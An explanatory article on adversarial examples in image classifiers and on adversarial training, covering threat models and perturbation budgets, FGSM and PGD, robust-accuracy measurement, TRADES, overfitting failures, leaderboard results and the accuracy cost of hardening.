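# Adversarial hardening of neural networks and retraining against new attacks

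## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial hardening is the practice of training or modifying a neural network so that its output stays stable when someone alters the input to cause a mistake. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure sets using examples with known answers. An image classifier uses a photograph's colour values to compute a score for each possible label, then outputs the label with the highest score. Classifiers that are very accurate on ordinary photographs can still give a confident wrong answer when someone adds a faint, carefully computed pattern to the picture.

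The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would judge its meaning the same. Other kinds of input can be adversarial too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions malicious programs that a malware detector classifies as harmless and advertisements that an ad-blocker classifies as ordinary content. Security researchers call this evasion, because the attacker changes only the input and leaves the finished model alone. Poisoning is a separate problem, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers both in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

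Hardening usually works only against the kinds of alteration its designers had in mind. When attackers come up with others, the owner of a deployed model can retrain it, but this takes time and may weaken protection the model already had. Telling whether retraining made a model more or less resistant requires a way to measure resistance, which researchers worked out most precisely on three collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, but in 100 classes, according to *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024), a dataset record from the library TIB. ImageNet is far larger, with millions of images and hundreds of object categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* by Russakovsky,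 Deng and colleagues (2014).

### Why small changes add up

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, using a slow optimisation method to find the alterations. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts the 2013 findings that on some datasets nobody could tell the altered image from the original by eye, and that an image built to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture or training data.

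In the best-known demonstration, from the 2014 paper, adding a small calculated perturbation to a picture of a panda made the network classify it as a gibbon with high confidence, according to OpenAI's description. The perturbation changed each colour value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has very many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in its output. Earlier researchers had guessed that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

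The arithmetic is short. Take a linear classifier for images the size of CIFAR-10's. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products; a positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". Suppose the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01, and the attacker may shift each number by at most 8/255, about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. To raise the total as far as possible, the attacker shifts a number up wherever its weight is positive and down wherever its weight is negative. One such shift adds about 0.0003 on average, which is nothing much. All of them together add

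ε × m × n = 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96,

where ε is the largest permitted shift, m the average magnitude of a weight and n the number of inputs. Every picture that scored between −0.96 and 0 can now turn from a dog into a cat. (The sum ignores the ends of the scale: a colour value already at 1 cannot go higher.)

Random noise of the same size has very little effect. If each shift has a random direction, the shifts mostly cancel. The expected change in the total is zero, and the typical change, if every weight has magnitude 0.01, is ε × m × √n, or about 0.017. The attacker's change is roughly 55 times larger, purely because the attacker knows which way to shift each input. This advantage grows with the number of inputs, so large size alone does not protect an image.

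A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but calculus supplies a substitute. Training a network involves a cost, a number that is high when the answer is wrong, and the gradient of the cost gives the direction in which to move each colour value to make the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size in that direction for every input at once:

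η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here η is the alteration, J the cost, θ the network's weights, x the image and y its correct label. Computing η takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training repeats many times. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 left the digits readable to people but made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

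The main evidence for the linear explanation is that such a crude method works at all. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether different models make the same mistakes, using digits altered to fool a deep network. When a simple linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the deep network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, did so 54.3% of the time. They conceded that linearity does not account for all of the shared mistakes. An attacker can exploit these shared mistakes by building an alteration against their own model and then trying it on someone else's.

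### What the attacker may do

No classifier can withstand arbitrary changes to its input. If an attacker can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, the classifier will correctly answer "cat". Every claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

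An attacker may want the model to give any wrong answer or a specific one. For a malware detector, usually the only error that matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless, which is a serious failure. The defender may not care about the opposite error at all.

For images, researchers mostly limit the permitted change by a norm, a measure of its overall size. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. If δ is the list of changes to the individual colour values, the l-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every value by up to 8/255. The l2 norm is the straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), so a limit on it allows large changes to a few values or tiny changes to all of them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of hardened classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity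 and 0.5 in l2 for both CIFAR collections, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet.

These two CIFAR budgets overlap, but neither contains the other, so training against one gives no guarantee against the other. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, as the l-infinity budget allows, makes a change with an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5. That l2 budget lets the attacker move a single colour value by half its range, about sixteen times what the l-infinity budget allows.

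The budgets are conventions, and people have criticized them for more than one reason. They are supposed to be small enough that the correct label never changes. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is still unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs spot the altered images almost perfectly, while other attack methods succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. It also presents evidence that results on small images such as CIFAR-10's do not carry over well to larger ones. The detection argument is somewhat weaker if the attacker knows about the detector and designs the alteration to evade it as well.

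Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. They defend the limits as exact, and argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. Resistance to small norm-bounded changes is therefore a minimum requirement, at least for images. For malware, closeness to the original may not matter, because the attacker can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage.

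Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can typically only send inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, following the old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. The defender may still keep a secret comparable to an encryption key, provided it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the model. Resistance to a white-box attacker implies resistance to a black-box one, but not vice versa.

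### Counting what survives

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which the model gives the correct label under every alteration the threat model permits. When the threat model includes several kinds of alteration, union accuracy is the share of images that survive all of them, so that each image faces whichever kind is worst for it. Four images are enough to show how the figures come apart. Suppose the attacker can either change pixel values slightly or warp the picture slightly:

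| Image | Unaltered | Worst pixel change | Worst warp | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The model has a clean accuracy of 75% and a robust accuracy of 50% against each kind of change. Its union accuracy is only 25%, because the warp makes it misclassify image 2 and the pixel change makes it misclassify image 3. Image 4 counts as a failure in both cases because the model misclassifies it even unchanged, and making no change is always permitted. Averaging the two robust accuracies would give 50% and hide the fact that the model withstands both kinds of change on only one image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define both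 measures in terms of error rates. For sets of permitted changes S₁ to Sₙ, the average measure is the mean of the n separate error rates, and the worst-case measure is the error rate over the union of all the sets. They prefer the worst-case measure for security purposes because a real attacker can choose which kind of change to use.

Average accuracy across attacks can be much higher than union accuracy. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) hardened a CIFAR-10 classifier against l2 changes alone. Its accuracy was 91.17% on clean images, 69.7% against l2 changes, 28.41% against l-infinity changes, 44.94% against colour shifts and 2.08% against slight spatial warps. The average over the four attacks was about 36%, but the union accuracy was 1.24%, so an attacker with all four methods could defeat the model on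 nearly every image.

Even union accuracy covers only attackers who use one kind of change per image. It doesn't cover an attacker who both rotates an image slightly and adds a little noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in a simple linear setting, this combination is stronger than either change alone.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure exactly because the definition requires a correct answer under *every* permitted alteration, and there are far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it in reasonable time as the problem grows. In practice, testers search for a damaging alteration and count the images on which the search fails. Because a poor search can miss damaging alterations, the published number is an upper bound, and the true robust accuracy may be lower but not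 higher. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that gives a lower bound, often far below the true figure. The overestimates have been large enough to matter. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that their set of searches, AutoAttack, gave a lower figure than the original papers for 48 of 49 models.

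### A better search or a new kind of change

Researchers use the word "attack" both for a kind of change to an input and for a method of searching for such a change, which causes a lot of confusion. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use notation to distinguish the two. The attack space T(x) is the set of all altered versions of an image x that the attacker may use, such as every image within an l2 distance of 0.5. The ideal attack picks the member of T(x) on which the model does worst. Nobody can compute this in general, so real attackers use a procedure that approximates it. One such procedure is projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps, while the fast gradient sign method takes only one step.

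An attack family is a type of permitted change, such as bounded pixel changes, spatial warps or colour shifts. An attack algorithm is a method of searching within a family. Dai and colleagues describe the usual contest as one in which the defender knows the permitted changes before building the model, and the attacker chooses the algorithm after seeing the defence. A defender can therefore fairly limit a claim of robustness to small pixel changes, but not to the attack algorithms that existed when the model was built.

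A new attack might cut a model's robust accuracy from 60% to 20%. If the attack is a better algorithm for searching within the family the model was hardened against, the model's true robustness has not changed, and the 60% figure was always too high. The defender has to measure again and check whether the defence did more than obstruct the older searches. If it did not, the remedy is a different defence or training with the stronger search.

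If the new attack belongs to a new family, the old 60% figure may still be accurate for the changes it covered. Carlini and colleagues say that such an attack does not "break" the defence, since the defence never claimed to resist it, but that the finding is useful because it shows that the claim may have little practical use. The defender must widen the threat model and train on the new kind of change, because searching harder within the old family will not help. The defender must then check that the model still resists the old kind.

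Increasing the budget for a known type of attack is closer to this second case. Moving from 8/255 to 12/255 admits images that the first threat model excluded, so a model can fail on them even if the earlier measurements were correct. Dai and colleagues treat it this way in their 2025 experiments, where some of the "new" attacks are the old ones with a larger budget.

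## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training hardens a classifier by attacking it while it is still learning. Ordinary training takes a labelled image, measures how wrong the network's answer is and adjusts the weights to make it less wrong. Adversarial training first searches for an alteration that makes the answer as wrong as possible, and then adjusts the weights using the altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with their one-step attack. Most later work builds on Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who started by writing down what a hardened network should achieve:

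min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In this formula, as before, x is an image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. S is the set of alterations δ that the threat model permits, and L is the loss, called the cost J in the fast gradient sign method. The "max" term is the largest loss that a permitted alteration of one image can cause. E is the average of that loss over the images the classifier will face, estimated from the training set. "Min" selects the weights that make this average as small as possible.

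The attacker's problem is thus part of the trainer's problem. If the trainer could solve both exactly and reach a loss near zero, no permitted alteration would fool the network, whichever algorithm the attacker used. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer lowers the loss against one search procedure and hopes that other procedures would not find alterations with a much higher loss.

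### One training step

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the search. Each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where xₜ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves an image that has left the permitted set back to the nearest permitted one. With an l-infinity budget, projecting just means clipping each colour value separately. A full training step goes like this:

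1. Shift every colour value of the image by a random amount within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, and move each value by α in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its original, or off the 0-to-255 scale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the loss on the resulting image and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.

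Suppose a colour value is 100/255 in the original image, the step is 2/255, the budget is 8/255, and raising the value always raises the loss. Without the random shift, the value climbs to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. With the random shift, the value can start anywhere from 92 to 108. From 95, it takes seven steps to reach the limit, passing through 97, 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107 before the last step is clipped from 109 to 108. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move at once, and the best direction for one can change as the others move, so several small steps usually find an image with a higher loss than one big step does.

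For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. They searched from only one random starting point each time because training makes many passes over the same images, and each pass, called an epoch, supplies a new starting point.

It isn't obvious that the fifth item on the list should work, because adjusting the weights also changes which alteration is the most damaging. Lowering the loss on one altered image might just raise it on another. By Danskin's theorem, for smooth functions, a small enough step against the gradient computed at the worst point lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and PGD finds the worst point only approximately. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway, and the loss on altered images fell steadily during training.

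They also checked how much the search was likely to miss. For five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at altered images that were about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, yet their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do better than PGD. They acknowledged that some isolated, much more damaging image could still exist, but gradient methods would have a hard time finding it.

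The network also has to be large enough. It must learn a boundary between classes that keeps the whole box of permitted alterations around each image on the same side as the image, and this boundary can be much more complicated than one that only separates the original images. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify accurately under ordinary training. For their main CIFAR-10 result, they made the network's layers ten times wider.

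### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

PGD needs a new gradient for every step, which makes training several times slower. A faster alternative is to train against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the colour value in the example from 100 to 108 in one step. When the budget is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with larger budgets had no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of altered images that a network can learn to handle only those.

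For example, suppose that raising one colour value increases the loss from 0.2 to 1.6 at +4/255, but that the loss then falls to 0.1 at +8/255. The gradient at the original value points upward, so FGSM jumps to +8/255, where the loss is 0.1 and the network appears to have resisted the attack. PGD, moving in steps of 2/255, reaches +4/255, where the loss is 1.6. A loss that rises and falls like this lowers the training loss just as well as real robustness would.

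The failure, called catastrophic overfitting, often comes suddenly in the middle of a run that had been going well. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. In a single epoch, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, though the network still resisted FGSM. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches (a batch is the small group of images used for one weight update). Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The directions in which FGSM and PGD altered the images went from closely aligned (cosine 0.82) to unrelated (cosine 0.00). From then on, the network was in effect training on clean images, because FGSM was no longer really attacking it.

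Training doesn't repair the damage because the training loss hardly changes between the robust weights and the collapsed ones, so its gradient barely pushes the weights back. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust version to the collapsed one, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD lost 69–77% of its value. Weak tests also fail to detect the problem. After the collapse, a three-step PGD attack put robust accuracy at 86%.

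Single-step adversarial training can fail completely at larger budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for single-step training of a larger CIFAR-10 network. Plain FGSM training gave a robust accuracy of 74.72% at a budget of 2/255 but 0.00% at 12/255. Clean accuracy at 12/255 was still 80.23%, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the failure. Starting FGSM from a random point, an early remedy, also gave 0.00% at this budget. A variant with stronger random noise reached 30.17%, and the paper's proposed method, which changes the shape of the single step, reached 32.13%.

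Pan's remedy changes the weights rather than the attack. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights that favors recent values and changes much more slowly than the weights do. Pan's program tests the network against PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to this average if robust accuracy has dropped sharply. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% over four runs with the reset. The reset does not rescue plain FGSM training, because the average eventually follows the weights into collapse. To work, it needs extra terms in the loss that keep the network's outputs on clean and altered images close together.

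### TRADES and its weighting term

Keeping those two outputs close is also the idea behind TRADES, a widely used alternative to the loss of Mądry and colleagues. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error, which is 100% minus its robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

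Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that a permitted alteration can push across the decision boundary. In the four-image table of the previous section, the robust error against pixel changes was 50%. Image 4, which the classifier got wrong even unaltered, contributed 25 points of natural error, and image 3 contributed 25 points of boundary error.

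TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it looks for the classifier f that minimises

E [ φ(f(X)·Y) + max over X′ of φ(f(X)·f(X′)/λ) ].

X is an image, Y is its label and X′ is any permitted alteration of X. The classifier's score f(X) is positive for one class and negative for the other, and φ is a loss that is high for negative numbers and falls as its input grows. The left-hand term is large when the score has the wrong sign for the label. The right-hand term is large when some alteration gives a score with the opposite sign to the original image's score. This term doesn't contain the label, so it rewards consistency whether or not the answer is correct.

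λ controls how much consistency counts. When λ is very large, the right-hand term is almost constant and only accuracy on clean images matters. When λ is small, even slight disagreement adds a large penalty. For more than two classes, the usual implementation compares the two lists of output probabilities and multiplies the penalty by a weight β, so a large β corresponds to a small λ.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness with points on a line whose correct label switches at every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows the switches exactly has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can always push a point into the next interval. One that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. The example is rather artificial because the attacker's change also changes the correct label, which the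 budgets used for images are supposed to prevent. It shows that the two goals can conflict, but not how much they do for photographs.

The trade-off is less clear-cut in experiments. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the same vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with different values of β. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how they relate.

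| β | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.22% | 95.21% |
| 3 | 71.31% | 94.35% |
| 4 | 71.06% | 94.07% |
| 5 | 70.98% | 93.39% |
| 6 | 70.69% | 93.07% |

Clean accuracy falls as β rises, as the theory predicts. But robust accuracy hardly changes, and it also falls when β goes above 3, so a larger penalty gave no benefit. Wu and colleagues note that earlier researchers found that a β of 5 worked best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that dominate this field. The best setting seems to depend on the network.

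### Robust overfitting

When TRADES appeared, Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10, against at most 47% for a group of earlier defences. Much of its apparent lead over plain PGD training depended on when training stopped. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on new images after every epoch. It peaked at 56.8%, about the same as TRADES, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight adjustments. It then declined to 48.6%, even though the loss on altered training images kept falling.

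Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Ordinary training rarely has the problem: people usually train for as long as they can, and accuracy on new images holds steady or improves. Under adversarial training they found the decline on every dataset they tried. These are the robust accuracies that follow from their error rates:

| Dataset and budget | Best during training | End of training |
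|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting. It comes from training against a weak attack and destroys nearly all resistance to PGD within an epoch. Robust overfitting happens even when the training attack is strong, but it takes many epochs and removes only part of the resistance.

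The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues picked that epoch using the test images, which slightly inflates the result; setting aside some training images for this is fairer. They also tried penalising large weights, masking out parts of images and blending images together, but none of these beat early stopping. Lowering the learning rate more gradually only smoothed the decline and gave a lower peak, and changing the size of the network did not prevent the decline. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes improved on early stopping, although robust accuracy then varied wildly from one epoch to the next.

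The main remedy has since become extra data, usually synthetic images from image-generating diffusion models. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on only the real CIFAR-10 images and reached 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training mix was synthetic images, drawn from a pool of 50 million, accuracy rose to 73.77%. They used no early stopping. In another experiment, tripling the length of training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52%, whereas robust overfitting would be expected to lower it.

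Training programs commonly add weight averaging and label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Researchers have also changed the attack used in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that one such method, BETA, does about as well as standard methods with early stopping and much better at the end of training. Diffusion models' internal representations can also serve as an additional training signal. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), this slightly raised the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network already trained on synthetic images, from 67.31% to 67.86%.

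### From 46% to about 75%

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was the first with substantial resistance to a strong white-box attack. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Their network for MNIST's handwritten digits classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tried, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. They called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

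The result has held up well. RobustBench lists a model from the same paper at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points below the original PGD figure, while an unhardened network scores 0.0%. It also lists TRADES at 53.08% and the early-stopped PGD training of Rice and colleagues at 53.42%, which supports the claim that early stopping helped about as much as the TRADES loss.

The highest AutoAttack figure on the list is 75.28%, for a network with an add-on called MeanSparse, but this figure is too high. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the leaderboard, gives it as the score of the most robust model. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added an operation before each activation function of a trained network. The operation replaces any internal value close to its average over the training images with that average. They reported that this raised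 robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

Within the flattened range, the operation's output is constant, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows gradients can't determine which way to go. RobustBench records a further test in which the attacker replaces the operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. Robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without the add-on. RobustBench similarly lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the network without the add-on. The reported gains therefore came from the original attack's failure to find inputs that fool the network.

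The underlying network therefore ranks first, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. Its training combines most of the methods above: ten PGD steps of size 2/255, the TRADES loss with β at 5, label smoothing, weight averaging and 300 million synthetic images.

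Two results outside the leaderboard are higher. Wu and colleagues got 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy, from a large vision transformer. It is an ordinary adversarially trained network with no added operation to block gradients, so there is less reason to expect a correction like the one MeanSparse needed. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% for a network trained only on unaltered images. Its internal units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulled towards agreement with its neighbours. The oscillators start in random states, so the same image can produce different outputs, and testing the network requires a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over repeated runs. Habibi and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with the leaderboard's. The best robust accuracy for a conventional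 network under the standard test is about 75%.

Perfect robust accuracy is probably out of reach at this perturbation budget, even for people. Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network and estimated that human accuracy levels off at around 90%. Roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels. The study was small, but it suggests that a robust accuracy of 75% should be compared with a ceiling of about 90%.

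### What changes inside the network

The most direct effect of adversarial training is to make the network's output scores change less when someone alters the image. Mądry and colleagues measured this through the loss, which depends on those scores. In their test with 100,000 starting points per image, the highest losses PGD found were far smaller on the hardened networks than on ordinary ones. Pan's training method uses a more direct measure, the squared distance between the scores for a clean image and those for its altered version. Dividing the change in output by the size of the alteration would give the slope of the network's function in the direction of the attack, which hardening reduces.

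Hardened networks also seem to rely on different features, the patterns in an image that a network uses to tell classes apart. Amini and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe "non-robust" features that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. They say adversarial training weakens the influence of these features without removing them. They cited the gains from MeanSparse as evidence that some remain, but that evidence is weak now that a stronger attack has erased the gains.

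Attacks carried over from one network to another give better evidence. Mądry and colleagues built alterations on other copies of their CIFAR-10 network and tested them on the hardened one, which had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Alterations built on an ordinary copy lowered its accuracy only to 86.0%, while those built on a separately trained hardened copy, with the same seven-step attack and budget, lowered it to 64.2%. If hardening only made a network less sensitive in general, it is hard to see why the source of the alterations would matter so much. It is more likely that the two hardened copies use similar features and the ordinary copy uses different ones.

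Some of those features may be closer to the ones people use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, who showed people images altered to fool a network. The images misled people more often when the network had been adversarially trained.

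## What hardening costs in accuracy, data and computing

Hardening usually lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary images. A hardened network relies less on features that a tiny change can reverse, but many of those features help to classify ordinary images. Hardening also needs more training data and several times as much computing as standard training.

### The gap in clean accuracy

Papers on hardening usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but rarely what a similar network scores without hardening. Bunzel built VanillaBench to fill that gap. It compares the clean accuracy of each of 186 hardened models from RobustBench, under four threat models, with that of several unhardened models. These include the best and the median model on a public leaderboard, the best model available in the year the hardened one appeared, and a model with the same or a similar architecture. The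 table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Threat model | Hardened models | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

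The measured loss of accuracy can vary a lot with the unhardened network chosen for comparison. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the most robust on RobustBench after the corrections to MeanSparse, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% on CIFAR-10. That is 2.3 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a smaller network of the same type, and 5.8 points below the best unhardened model. On the 10,000 test images, the hardened network makes 632 mistakes, the ordinary WideResNet 400 and the best unhardened model 50.

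For someone deciding what to deploy, the relevant gap is the one to the best model, because they would be giving that model up. But this gap also includes advantages unrelated to hardening. The best ImageNet reference, at 91.0%, is CoCa, whose developers trained it on billions of images from outside ImageNet. VanillaBench also has references for models without extra data, but it lists the best of those at 91.0% too, so the leaderboard's labels for extra data are probably unreliable.

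The architecture-matched gap is closer to the effect of hardening itself, but it is a rough estimate because 94 of the 184 matches use a related architecture instead of the same one. It may also be too small, since about a quarter of the hardened CIFAR models had additional training data and the ImageNet references used an older training recipe. In the cleanest comparison, Mądry and colleagues trained the same design with and without hardening, and hardening lowered accuracy by 7.9 points. The average gap for exact matches under the same threat model is also 7.9 points.

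Newer models lose less accuracy to hardening. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of hardened models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, and the gap to the best unhardened model fell from 25 points to under 14. No hardened model beats its matched reference by more than 0.4 points.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple kind of data for which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average just above zero for class +1 and just below zero for class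 −1.

Suppose each of 10,000 weak features leans by 0.03 toward the right class. A single one is almost useless, but their average points to the right class 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on them. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can turn each lean of +0.03 into −0.03, and the average then points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature.

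A count of 10,000 inputs shows why even a better classifier can't avoid this tradeoff. Suppose the strong feature points to the wrong class in 500 of them. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes only 100 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features on at least 400 of these 500, or 80%. Now suppose an attacker reverses the weak features of all 10,000 inputs. In the other 9,500, the strong feature is right, but the weak features now disagree with it. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the original 500, so it follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at most 1,900 right. In the original 500, both kinds of feature now point to the wrong class. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

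If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p). When p is 95%, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% for both. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the data's distribution.

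Real images may not be like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the l-infinity distance between images with different labels. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. An attacker with that budget can't move an image even halfway to one of another class. Yang and colleagues also proved that when classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image.

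Their proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier. Building one would require knowing every image that could belong to each class, not just 50,000 examples. They blame the remaining gap on training methods. The hardened networks they tested did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this difference for some methods.

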